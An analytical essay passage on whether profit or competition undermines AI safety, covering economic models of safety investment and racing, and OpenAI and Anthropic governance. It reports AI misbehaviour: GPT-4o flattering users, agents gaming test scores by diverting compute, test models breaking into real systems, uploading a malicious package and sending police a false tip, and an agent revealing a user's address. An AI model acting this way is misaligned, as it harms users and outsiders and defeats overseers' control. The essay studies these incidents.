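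The best-known recent version of the second objection is in the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson's *Liberty, Equality, and Private Government* (2015), a pair of lectures on employers' power. In the chapter *Private Government*, she asks readers to imagine a government that gives almost everyone a superior to obey. The superiors can change their orders without notice, and the people below them can neither elect nor remove them. Anderson thinks most American workplaces are like this. She calls the arrangement private government and describes bosses as "largely unaccountable to those who are governed" (quoted in Maden, 2026).

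Anderson writes about employees, who take orders, whereas the weedkiller company doesn't order its neighbours to do anything. But the neighbours are worse off in one respect. Employees can resign, though they lose a lot by doing so, while the neighbours can't escape the company's decision without moving house.

The history of companies also weakens the idea that they are simply private property. Bebchuk and Tallarita cite figures showing that more than three-quarters of the charters American states granted before 1800 were for public services such as water supply, turnpikes and canals, and only 4% were for manufacturing, farming or trade. People regarded limited liability as an extraordinary privilege that only a public benefit could justify. States later offered it to any business, so this history doesn't prove that companies owe the public anything today. But the public still gave shareholders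 their protection from the neighbours' claims.

Friedman's own reasoning supports the second objection too. He thought it intolerable for an unelected manager to tax people for the public good, and it seems no better for one to decide how much contamination the neighbours must put up with. The objection also applies to a charity's director or a trustee with no financial stake, so it is no reason to prefer a nonprofit to a company. It supports arrangements that let the people affected vote on a decision, challenge it in court or refuse to accept it.

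The objection can't apply to every decision that affects other people. A shop that closes may hurt a whole street, and if every such choice needed a vote, very few would get made. The objection is most convincing when a harm is serious and hard to reverse, and the people who suffer it can't avoid it. Elections don't always give those people a say. If the groundwater flows across a border, the people on the other side have no vote in the company or in the legislature that regulates it.

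### Whether motive matters in itself

Adam Smith observed in 1776 that we owe our dinner to the self-interest of the butcher, the brewer and the baker, not to their kindness. Self-interest serves customers because they can judge the meat and go to another butcher if it is bad. But it does much less to protect people who live downstream of the slaughterhouse.

Friedman shared Smith's doubts about people who "affected to trade for the public good". He thought companies often describe self-interested actions as social responsibility, for example when they improve a town to attract better workers. Residents benefit from the improvements either way, so the company's motive hardly matters to them.

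Motives matter more when circumstances change. Suppose one manager chooses the safer weedkiller for fear of a lawsuit and another chooses it out of concern for the neighbours. They act the same way until the company's lawyers report that nobody could ever prove where the chemical came from. The first manager then has no reason to keep paying for the safer formula, but the second still does.

Richard Titmuss, a British scholar of social policy, argued in 1970 that paying for blood could make it less safe and would discourage people from giving it. He compared Britain, where people gave blood for free, with the United States, where many sold it. Sellers had a reason to hide illnesses such as hepatitis, which doctors couldn't yet detect reliably in blood.

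Later evidence partly supports him. In a Swedish experiment published in 2008, Carl Mellström and Magnus Johannesson offered some people about $7 to take the health examination required of new blood donors. The share of women who agreed fell from 52% without payment to 30% with it, while men showed no significant change. When people could give the $7 to charity instead, the effect disappeared. But the experiment measured willingness to become a donor, not actual donations. In 2013 Nicola Lacetera, Mario Macis and Robert Slonim reviewed field studies of 19 rewards for giving blood, such as gift cards, and found that 18 of them increased donations, with little sign that the blood was less safe.

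Technology has also reduced the danger that worried Titmuss most. The United States pays people for plasma, the liquid part of blood, and supplies more than half of what the world's manufacturers use. The manufacturers test the plasma for infections and treat it to destroy viruses, so patients no longer have to rely on the donor's honesty.

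## Do buyers and rivals push AI companies towards safety or away from it?

Plasma manufacturers have a commercial reason to test the plasma they buy, since they would lose their customers if it made people ill. If AI buyers could force developers to take similar care, the motives of the people running AI companies would matter less. Competitors might add to that pressure by offering safer products, or they might make every developer rush. Researchers have formally modeled both possibilities, and events in 2025 and 2026 give some idea of which models fit the industry.

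### What business customers will pay for

A travel agency that lets a chatbot talk to its customers has good reason to care what it tells them. If the chatbot gives someone bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency loses goodwill and may have to pay a fine. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, uses this example to introduce a model in which one developer supplies a language model to several competing businesses, its clients. Events happen in four steps:

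1. The developer decides how much safety training to do, which benefits every client.
2. Each client bargains with the developer over its fee.
3. Each client decides how much further safety training to do, which benefits only that client.
4. The clients compete to sell their own products.

Accidents cost the clients money, and training a model on more safety data makes accidents rarer. The developer pays nothing when an accident happens, so it cares about safety only because clients will pay more for a model that causes fewer accidents.

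Suppose five clients sell close substitutes (0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1), and doubling the safety data halves the cost of accidents (a learning exponent of 1). If one client lowers its costs by a cent per sale, its profit rises by about 1.41 cents for each sale it was already making, because it also takes sales from its competitors. The other four together lose about 1.03 cents, so the industry gains only 0.38 cents. The clients' customers benefit from lower prices, which brings the total gain to 1.19 cents.

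A client keeps adding safety data until the next batch would cost more than it saves. With these figures, the amount it aims for grows with the square root of its gain from lower costs. The clients' target is therefore √(1.41/0.38), or about 1.9, times the level that maximizes the industry's total profit, and √(1.41/1.19), or about 1.09, times the level that maximizes market welfare, which Tsoy defines as the industry's profit plus the benefit consumers get from their purchases. Competition makes the clients buy slightly too much safety for market welfare.

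The result depends on the number of clients. With two instead of five, the target is about 6% below the level best for market welfare. But adding clients also makes each one smaller, so each has less to gain from its own safety work. Going from two clients to five lowers the target by about a fifth, even though the target is then higher than the clients would choose together.

The developer has a weaker incentive. Suppose it charges a subscription and has the same bargaining power as each client (0.5), and the value of its general training to a particular business grows with the square root of the amount (a transferability of 0.5). The developer can recover only half of what the training saves its five clients, so it stops once another dollar of training would save them only $2 in total. It ends up doing a quarter of the training that would be best if it and its clients decided together.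 If it charged by the token, it would do only about an eighth, because a higher price per token also makes clients buy fewer tokens, so it recovers less.

These fractions apply when the clients also do some safety training. Each client then makes up for the developer's shortfall, so the clients' products are no more dangerous. The shortfall still wastes money, because five companies separately do work that one could have done for all of them. But if the developer did so much training that clients added none, its weaker incentive would affect the public. With the same figures, the developer would stop at about 70% of the training that would be best for market welfare.

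Market welfare also leaves out the harm that accidents do to consumers, unless the clients have to pay for it. Tsoy adds this harm in an appendix, and it can reverse the main result. In the example with five clients, the 9% excess disappears once the harm that nobody pays for exceeds about 22% of what accidents cost the clients. If the two are equal, the clients' target is about 20% too low. (This assumes that enough training could eliminate the harm.)

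Tsoy excludes catastrophes altogether, so the good news about competition applies to faults such as bad advice and offensive answers.

In the model, if the law only moved existing liability from the clients to the developer, the developer would charge higher fees and nobody's safety spending would change. New liability usually increases that spending, but it also makes AI less profitable for everyone and can leave them with less to spend on safety. A strict enough safety standard could drive the developer out of the market.

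Some clients are big enough to bargain hard. The New Republic (2026) reports that two business customers, probably SpaceX and Microsoft, provide about a fifth of Anthropic's revenue. Either could afford to test a model thoroughly before buying access, and losing either would hurt Anthropic's revenue badly.

### When users reward what harms them

The businesses in Tsoy's model know what accidents cost them, but a person who asks a chatbot for personal advice may never find out that the advice was bad, and may prefer it to good advice.

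In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. In one stage of training, a model writes answers, several signals score them, and the model learns to give more answers like those that score well. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, and OpenAI believes that the changes in the update together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

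Before the launch, the automated tests looked good and most people in a small trial seemed to like the new version, but some of OpenAI's expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. The release process included no test for flattery, and OpenAI launched the update because the trial users had responded well. It began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release.

In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Neither account mentions revenue as a reason for the launch, and a nonprofit that wanted its chatbot to be popular could have made the same mistake. The quick withdrawal suggests that companies correct faults once they become obvious, but a model that was only slightly too agreeable might have stayed in use for years with excellent ratings. OpenAI has since promised to block a launch over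 this kind of behaviour even if users in a trial like the model.

Longer conversations add to profit more directly when a company sells advertising. Suppose a user pays $20 a month for a chatbot, and each hour of conversation costs the company 4 cents in computing. The company loses 4 cents if the user stays for another hour, so it has no reason to prolong the conversation unless that keeps the user subscribing. If the chatbot is free and earns 10 cents an hour from advertisements, the extra hour brings in 6 cents after costs, so the company gains from anything that keeps people talking, including flattery.

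OpenAI has introduced advertisements into the free version of ChatGPT. Zoë Hitzig, a researcher there, resigned over them in February 2026. According to The New Republic, she alleged that the company risked copying social media businesses that design their products to hold people's attention. Advertising does give OpenAI an incentive to do the same, but her resignation doesn't show that it has already changed ChatGPT's answers.

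An AI company that sells mainly to businesses still has reasons to please individual users. Anthropic told investors that people who enjoy using Claude on their own often persuade their employers to buy it, and called them a "powerful top-of-funnel engine". It also conceded that nobody yet fully understands how regular use affects mental health or cognitive development. If flattery made people more enthusiastic about Claude, it could also increase sales to their employers.

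Buyers don't seem to punish AI companies for being cautious. In March 2026, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, reported on how ten chatbots responded to people planning violent attacks. Claude was one of two that consistently refused to help, and the only one that actively tried to talk them out of it. The revenue of Anthropic, which makes Claude, has still grown enormously. But most of its customers probably chose Claude for other reasons, such as its programming ability, so this growth doesn't prove that refusing to help attackers increases revenue.

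Buyers don't always wait for evidence of safety either. Meta's Muse agent, which carries out tasks for its users, reached the top of Apple's App Store within days of its launch in September 2026. In one reported case, it accepted a low offer for an item a user was selling on Facebook Marketplace, then gave the buyer the seller's home address without telling the seller. People deciding whether to download Muse in its first week could hardly have known it might do this.

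*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that this problem will grow. Unless companies have to pay for the risk that an AI system pursues aims its owners didn't intend (misalignment), the economy drifts towards output that people "can neither understand nor control". The proposed remedy is to improve people's ability to check what AI has done. A customer is much more likely to spot a mistake in a ten-line program than in a month's work by a team of agents.

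### Racing to be first

Tsoy also finds that when several developers compete, clients pay lower fees but each developer's safety spending stays the same. In that model, safety costs money but takes no extra time. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) studies a contest in which a team can lose its lead by being cautious.

In one model, two teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ. Each team chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the higher score, which is capability minus safety, finishes first. Its AI works as planned with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

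A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and the other team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between them. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins. If e is 1, it considers the other team's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose neither team knows how capable either of them is, and both have chosen the same s. Each then has an even chance of winning. One team considers lowering its safety by a tiny amount, ε, which has two effects:

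- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, because the AI works with probability s and the team then gets 1 instead of 1 − e. The expected gain is ε × s × e/μ.
- In the half of cases in which it would have won anyway, a disaster becomes more likely by ε. The expected loss is ε/2.

The team keeps cutting safety until the gain equals the loss, which happens at s = μ/(2e). The chance of disaster is therefore 1 − μ/(2e), or zero if μ is at least 2e. If μ and e are both 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. If both teams chose complete safety, each would still have an even chance of winning and there would be no danger, but a team that expects the other to be careful does better by taking a small risk.

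With n teams, n replaces the 2 in the formula, so adding a third team raises the risk to 67%. The risk falls when teams differ more in capability, because a team then gains less by skimping on safety. It also falls when enmity, e, is lower. If each of two teams valued the other's success a fifth as much as its own, perhaps because it owned shares in the other, e would be 0.8 and the risk 37.5%.

More surprisingly, knowing more about capabilities makes the race more dangerous. The table shows the risk for two teams when μ is 1.

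| What each team knows | Risk when e = 1 | Risk when e = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% |
| Its own capability | 67% | 56% |
| Both teams' capabilities | 67% | 42% |

A team that knows it is weak takes more risks to catch up, and a leader that knows its rival is close behind can't take many precautions without risking its lead. Judging by public tests of AI models, today's developers are closer to the situation in the last row than to the one in the first.

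The direction of the result is more believable than its size, because the percentages depend on stark assumptions: there is only one winner, nobody learns from smaller accidents, and every precaution slows a team down. In practice, some precautions also improve the product, as training on people's ratings originally did.

Profit is not part of the model. Enmity could come from a company's fear of losing sales, a government's fear of a hostile country, or scientists' belief that only their own laboratory can be trusted. The founders of a nonprofit who think a careless competitor would destroy the world might feel more enmity than a company that would only lose some customers. Taking AI away from for-profit companies would therefore end this kind of race only if it also changed how the teams felt about losing.

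### A careful developer among for-profit rivals

Some founders joined the race hoping that a developer with a public purpose could make it safer. The economist Joshua Gans tested this hope under generous assumptions in *Would OpenAI's High-Minded Goals have ever worked?* He assumed that AGI is possible, and that a safe version is too and costs little extra to make. He also assumed that donors or investors will support a socially minded developer that earns less than it could, as long as it breaks even. For-profit companies in his analysis can also build AGI, at considerable cost, and don't mind selling an unrestricted version that does harm.

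Some invented numbers show how his argument works. Ten million people want AGI, and serving them costs nothing. Six million of them would pay $200 for either a safe version or an unrestricted one. The other four million would pay $200 for the safe version but $500 for the unrestricted one.

A for-profit company with no competitors would sell both versions to charge different people different prices, earning $1.2 billion from the first group and $2 billion from the second. The socially minded developer would sell only the safe version and earn $2 billion from the two groups together. The for-profit company can therefore spend up to $3.2 billion on winning the race, while its opponent can spend only up to $2 billion. Gans expects the for-profit company to win.

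If the socially minded developer wins by luck, a for-profit company can still enter the market with the unrestricted version and earn up to $2 billion. The socially minded developer's head start protects the public only if that version would cost more than $2 billion to build, because the company would then stay out.

If the rival enters, the careful developer could give the safe version away, but the rival would keep all four million customers by cutting its price to $300. To be sure of winning them over, the careful developer would have to pay each of them $300 to use the safe version, or $1.2 billion in total. In Gans's account, competition can even increase the harm, because the rival cuts its price and more people then use the unrestricted version. A developer that foresees this has little reason to compete hard.

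Gans has softened this conclusion slightly. The abstract of a 2023 working paper, *Can Socially-Minded Governance Control the AGI Beast?*, stated that a socially minded developer has "neither the incentive nor ability" to minimise the use of unrestricted products once it faces for-profit competitors. The published version, *Can Socially Minded Governance Control the Artificial General Intelligence Beast?* (2025), says it could, but only at a "prohibitive financial cost".

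The result depends on some customers being willing to pay more for an AI system with fewer restrictions. Tsoy's travel agencies instead pay more for a model that behaves well. Which case applies depends on the customer and the danger. For example, a bank wants a chatbot that doesn't insult people, while the Pentagon wanted fewer restrictions on Claude than Anthropic would accept.

Gans's model also assumes that the developer can influence its competitors only by selling products. The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic hoped to change the industry through research and example as well, which his plain account of the model leaves out. He concludes that lasting safety would need a global project run by governments. But his argument also supports banning the unrestricted version, a less drastic step that would keep the for-profit company from selling it if enough countries enforced the ban.

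### Can market prices restrain the AI itself?

In these models, people decide how much risk to take. But companies increasingly hand decisions to AI agents, and market prices may influence those agents too. Gabor Pinter of the Bank for International Settlements, which is owned by central banks, examines this possibility in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026).

In Pinter's main example, a software company gives an agent some computing capacity. The agent pursues both the company's profit and a score that the owner doesn't value for its own sake. For example, it might spend computing power on passing performance tests without writing the software the owner wanted. Pinter calls this diversion, and the owner can't directly prevent it.

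Prices can discourage AI agents from diverting capacity away from useful work. If agents throughout the economy divert more capacity, companies have less useful AI, so they want fewer engineers and engineers' wages fall. Lower wages make the remaining useful AI work more profitable, which gives an agent that cares partly about profit a reason to return to useful work.

Shared risk works in the other direction. Diversion raises the chance of an event that destroys part of every company's income. Such an event would reduce the company's profits but not the agent's score. As the danger grows, useful work becomes less attractive to the agent, so it diverts more, which makes the event even more likely. In one illustration with a very severe loss, the economy can settle with agents diverting either about 3% or about 87% of capacity.

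Markets can also get the amount of AI wrong. In an economy with a single sector, people would be better off if every company cut its AI capacity slightly, because each owner ignores the risk that its agents create for others. With two sectors, the same cut can leave people worse off. In one example, using more AI to produce electronic devices makes software scarcer and more expensive, so agents in software companies return to useful work. A small charge on AI capacity raised welfare when it applied to one sector and lowered it when it applied to the other.

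Paying for better checks on agents doesn't always help. If every company did so, useful output and wages would rise, which would make useful AI work less profitable and partly cancel the benefit. But shifting a little spending from AI capacity to checking raised welfare in the economic model. This supports the argument that companies spend too much on making AI more powerful compared with controlling it.

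To gauge the magnitudes, Pinter asked four AI models for plausible values and collected twelve sets of answers. These implied that agents would divert between 1% and 6.6% of their capacity, and that the annual chance of a common loss was between 0.1% and 1.3%. Pinter defined such a loss as destroying at least 5% of total output, so even a 1.3% chance would be a serious risk. The models also described 36 scenarios, two of which implied that a loss was more likely than not. All these figures are AI models' opinions, and Pinter suggests estimating the real values from data on agents' behaviour.

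The reassuring part of the theory holds only if agents pursue their company's profit, because falling wages would not restrain an agent that pursued only a high test score.

### Tests that reached real systems

In the 2026 incidents, agents pursued a test too single-mindedly. That July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which Pinter cites as an example of agents harming other companies. Between July 30 and September 9, Anthropic disclosed four more incidents, in which Claude models had entered real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic found no sign that the models had tried to hide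 anything, but concluded that they had dismissed evidence that their surroundings were real and had carried on recklessly.

Other developers had similar failures. CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) described one, and The Indian Express reported that Google's Gemini had broken into three companies. In October, Anthropic said that Claude had also taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. One model had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The police called the two-month delay in discovering and reporting this "unacceptable", according to Fortune.

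These incidents affected two public benefit corporations and two ordinary for-profit companies, so a public purpose in the charter didn't prevent them. But the incidents aren't good evidence that profit was the cause. The companies earned nothing from the break-ins, and a state laboratory could have made the same configuration error. Rivalry may have encouraged the companies to rush their testing, but Anthropic's explanation doesn't establish that it did.

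Profit could still affect how much a company spends on preventing such accidents. Sealing off a test takes money and staff time, while people outside the company bear part of the damage from a leak. After its October review, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. It could have done this earlier, but some tests would have been slower or less realistic.

### Separating profit from rivalry

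One way to tell the two causes apart is to imagine the same developers first without any profit to earn, then without any rivals.

| Pressure | Without profit | Without rivals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Longer conversations sell more advertising | Disappears if the developer needs no advertising income | Remains |
| Clients keep part of the value of the developer's safety work | Disappears if the developer counts their savings as its own success | Remains |
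| Users give flattering answers good ratings | Remains if the developer wants to be popular | Remains, but users find it harder to leave |
| Caution may cost a developer the lead | Remains if it still hates to lose | Disappears |
| Outsiders suffer when a test goes wrong | Remains unless the developer cares about them | Remains |

Advertising is therefore the clearest case against the profit motive, while the pressure to keep up could affect any developer with a competitor. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors", according to The New Republic. For a company, the desire for profit and the fear of falling behind overlap, because a company that falls behind loses customers and finds it harder to raise money. A government laboratory wouldn't lose customers, but its officials might fear military defeat, which could push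 them to take even greater risks.

### Would a shared limit work?

If rivalry pushes AI companies away from safety, they could agree to slow down together. On November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on a series of limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability. A company could pass each limit only after showing that it had adequate safeguards (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). The same day, Anthropic announced a delay in training its next model.

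The developer from the earlier examples shows how much such an agreement might achieve. If the developer alone waits to run further tests, it gives up $2 billion in profit, of which $1.2 billion goes to rivals. If every developer waits, none of them takes the others' customers, so waiting costs this one only $0.8 billion, less than half as much. But testing saves the company just $0.4 billion, so if it cares only about profit, it will still want to release the model without waiting.

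However, the agreement would make other remedies work better. The company would need only $100 billion at stake, rather than $250 billion, before it chose to wait. Managers' motives would also matter more. Testing spares other people an expected $3.6 billion in harm. Managers acting alone would wait only if they counted each dollar of that harm as at least 44 cents of their own, but 11 cents would be enough if everyone else waited.

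Any limit needs a measure that all the companies accept. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and that companies could easily manipulate it.

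Kaplan also warned that the measure would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error on tasks. This training can make a model much better at programming, for example, without making it better at predicting text. A company could then stay below the limit while its models became more dangerous.

Exchanging figures is also risky, because teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model usually take more chances when they know how close the race is. But according to the same paper, secrecy makes it harder for teams to build trust and reach an agreement. Companies that promised to stay below a limit would also need a way to check that the others had kept their word.

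## Do public-spirited promises survive when money is at stake?

A shared limit on AI would work only if companies kept their word after doing so became expensive. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to serve humanity as well as their investors, and several events since 2019 have tested those promises. The table lists who had the legal right to decide in each case and who got their way.

| Test | Who had the formal power | Who prevailed |
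| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI takes investors' money, 2019 | The nonprofit's board | The board, on terms it wrote |
| OpenAI's board dismisses Sam Altman, November 2023 | The board | Altman, the employees and Microsoft |
| Investors make new money depend on conversion, 2024 | The board, subject to two attorneys general | Investors, in the first plan |
| *Not for Private Gain* letter, April 2025 | The attorneys general | The signatories on control, but not on the profit cap |
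| Settlement, October 2025 | The attorneys general and the board | The attorneys general on control, investors on profits |
| OpenAI drops "safely" from its stated mission | The board | The board |
| Elon Musk's lawsuit, May 2026 | A federal judge | OpenAI |
| Anthropic loosens its promise to pause, February 2026 | The board, after consulting the Trust | Management |
| Anthropic delays training, November 2026 | Management, under the board | Management |

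### How OpenAI came to depend on others

OpenAI had no shareholders to please in 2019. Its directors could have kept it a small laboratory, but they decided that donations would never pay for their plans. They moved the staff into a new for-profit company, and Microsoft invested $1 billion. The company warned every investor that its duty to its mission came before any duty to make a profit, and advised them to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation" (Fried and Reiter, 2026, *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*).

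These terms were good for the mission. Investors had capped returns and no vote on the directors. But the terms also made OpenAI dependent on people its board didn't control. Microsoft eventually committed up to $13 billion and supplied the computing power. Altman once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would stop if Microsoft cut off its servers, according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*.

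On November 17, 2023, four of the six members of OpenAI's board dismissed Altman as chief executive and director, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Greg Brockman, the chair, resigned in protest. Microsoft learned of the dismissal moments before the public did. When OpenAI's chief strategy officer told the board that it couldn't have a duty to let the company die, one director replied that destroying the company "could be consistent with the board's mission".

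The director may well have been right about the law, since the board owed its duties to the nonprofit's purpose and not to investors. But the board couldn't run the laboratory without its staff. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and their colleagues, and about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to follow them unless the board resigned. Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors who had dismissed Altman, signed the employees' letter. On November 22 the board gave in. Three of those four directors left the board, and Microsoft gained the right to send an observer to its meetings.

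People still disagree about why the board acted. An independent review blamed a breakdown in trust rather than safety concerns, as Stokel-Walker notes. Fried and Reiter think safety was at least part of the reason. The directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch only afterward, and former directors testified in 2026 that Altman had misled them, according to Fortune (2026). The two explanations overlap, because a board that can't believe its chief executive can't judge whether a model is safe. But the directors weren't trying to stop a particular release, so the episode is weak evidence about how a board weighs safety against profit. It is much stronger evidence that a board's legal powers can fail if the staff refuse to accept its decision.

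Six months later Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's safety work, resigned and moved to Anthropic. He complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. Altman acknowledged the criticism and said OpenAI had a lot more to do.

### The fight over OpenAI's conversion

In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion on terms that let investors ask for their money back if it didn't convert within two years. Fried and Reiter report that SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, also made new funding conditional on OpenAI replacing the capped company with an ordinary for-profit one. These investors had no vote on the conversion, but they could withhold their money or ask for it back.

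That December, OpenAI announced a plan that would have given them what they wanted. The nonprofit would sell its control of the business for shares and spend the proceeds on separate charitable projects. OpenAI's leaders called the change necessary to raise more money, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety.

*Not for Private Gain* was an open letter whose signatories had no formal power either. In April 2025 it asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop the plan. Two weeks later OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control, and credited its talks with civic leaders and the two attorneys general. It's hard to know how much the letter contributed, since the attorneys general were already examining the plan, but OpenAI gave up the part that the letter attacked most strongly.

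In the October 2025 settlement, investors got rid of the cap, and the attorneys general kept the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, in charge. The Foundation can also veto any change to the business's public purpose. Its right to appoint directors doesn't depend on how much of the business it owns, so it could sell almost its whole stake and still choose the board. Other shareholders can remove up to a third of the directors in a year with two-thirds of their votes, but the Foundation can immediately appoint replacements.

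The attorneys general succeeded where the 2023 board had failed, probably because OpenAI's employees and investors had no way to threaten them. The staff could move to Microsoft, but that wouldn't end the nonprofit's legal obligations. This is some evidence that outsiders with legal authority protect a mission better than directors who need the company's cooperation every day.

Directors must ignore profit in matters of safety and security, but there is room for argument about what those matters are. The attorneys general count every decision of the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee as a safety matter. Fried and Reiter expect this to cover many decisions, because most AI projects raise some safety question. If the committee seldom acts, though, directors could treat the same projects as ordinary business and weigh the profits. The committee's members are therefore crucial. Whitehead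 points out in *The IPO wave will enshrine the AI gods’ control over the future* that many of the directors who serve on both boards joined after Altman's return.

### A missing word

The nonprofit's tax filing for 2023 gave its mission as building AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The filing for 2024 omitted both safety and financial return, giving the mission only as ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. The directors made this change, and nobody else had a vote on it.

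The change matters less than it may seem. OpenAI had already used almost the same short wording in its 2018 charter, when it was still a pure nonprofit. The new business's legal charter also mentions developing the technology safely, and its rule about ignoring profit is much stronger than the dropped word "safely". But employees and the public can learn from a mission statement what to expect, and "safely" gave critics a simple standard to hold OpenAI to. OpenAI also dropped the phrase about financial return just as it was preparing to offer investors unlimited profits, which was at least more honest than keeping it.

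### What the verdict against Musk decided

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it $38 million in its early years, sued in August 2024. He accused Altman and Brockman of breaching a charitable trust by using money given for a public purpose to enrich themselves. After three weeks of testimony in May 2026, a jury of nine took about two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. The jury's finding was only advisory, but the judge accepted it the same day, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

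Musk lost his suit against OpenAI because of a three-year time limit, Fortune (2026) reported, so the jury never ruled on whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding purpose. It also did not need to decide whether Microsoft had helped with the alleged breach, or to consider OpenAI's defence that Musk had tried to hire away its staff for a rival business, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal.

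Although the verdict in OpenAI's favor doesn't establish that it kept its promises, it shows how hard it is for a donor to enforce them. A laboratory can turn into a large business in small steps over many years. By the time a donor is sure that the purpose has changed, the deadline for objecting to the earliest steps may have passed.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

During OpenAI's crisis in 2023, Anthropic's investors and customers kept asking whether the same thing could happen there. Its general counsel, Brian Israel, assured them it couldn't, TIME reported. That was good news for investors, but it should worry anyone who hopes Anthropic's trustees will one day stand up to them.

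Anthropic made its best-known promise in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* of September 2023, which sorted models into safety levels with stricter safeguards for the more dangerous ones. If a model reached a level before the safeguards for that level were ready, Anthropic would pause training or hold back the release. The board had to approve any change to the policy, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

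Anthropic has revised the policy several times. The October 2024 version gave the company more freedom to decide which safeguards were good enough, and extended the interval between some tests from three months to six. Anthropic said the longer interval would avoid rushed testing. In May 2025 it narrowed the security standard for its third level, so that the standard no longer covered sophisticated attacks by insiders. About a week later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it placed at that level.

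The largest change came in February 2026. Anthropic had promised to pause work on a model it considered dangerous, but now said it would not pause if a competitor had released a comparable or better one, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Fried and Reiter cite. They attribute the change to competition.

Anthropic's reasoning has some merit, since holding back a model does little good if people can already get the same abilities elsewhere. But if every developer adopted this exception, one careless release would free all the others from their promises. The exception also applies when rivals are close behind or ahead, which is when a company is most tempted to skimp on precautions.

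The Trust apparently didn't stop any of this, although by then it had the right to elect most of the board. The Trust's own choices may have made it less independent. In April 2026, Daniela Amodei, a co-founder and Anthropic's president, was one of the four directors it had elected. Before the listing, under an unpublished agreement with investors, some decisions could also require either the consent of a director chosen by investors or the votes of 61% of the board, which is more than four of its seven directors (57%).

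As of September 2026, the Trust had never set a red line or faced a major choice between profit and mission, according to a person familiar with its work. The Taiwanese article *領航者經營思維／美AI雙雄布局上市 商業與安全拉鋸*, from 聯合新聞網, relays this from the Financial Times. The trustees meet weekly and hear about new models before release, so they may have influenced decisions privately, but the Trust hasn't yet shown that it can refuse something when it has to.

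### The prospectus and the delay

Anthropic's prospectus uses the term "Company Purpose" 42 times in 318 pages and warns that the company can't promise to achieve it, the Los Angeles Times reported. Lawyers write such documents partly to prevent lawsuits, so neither the repetition nor the warning is good evidence of what Anthropic will do. The business plan is more informative. Anthropic told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it failed to build AI that speeds up AI development, according to the blog thezvi. The blog also concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would not slow down unless the rest of the industry did.

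Five weeks after the prospectus appeared, and 11 days after the shares began trading, Anthropic did slow down a little. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026) announced that the company would delay the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making AI more capable.

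The delay could be expensive. Anthropic's annualised revenue grew by $10 billion in October. If the delay set all growth back six weeks at that rate, annualised revenue would be about $14 billion lower than without the delay, or $1.2 billion a month, until the company caught up. The true cost is probably much smaller, because Anthropic can keep selling and improving its existing models and use the computers for other work.

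Its effect on the danger may be smaller still. The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, about a twentieth of the six weeks. Anthropic is continuing smaller experiments in the meantime, and its competitors can keep training.

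Two or three days is very little if the aim was to slow the whole field. But Anthropic said it wanted time to improve security and alignment, and six weeks of that work could be worthwhile even if dangerous capabilities arrive almost on schedule. The announcement also came on the same day as OpenAI's proposal for shared limits, and a company that has already delayed its own training is better placed to ask others to do the same.

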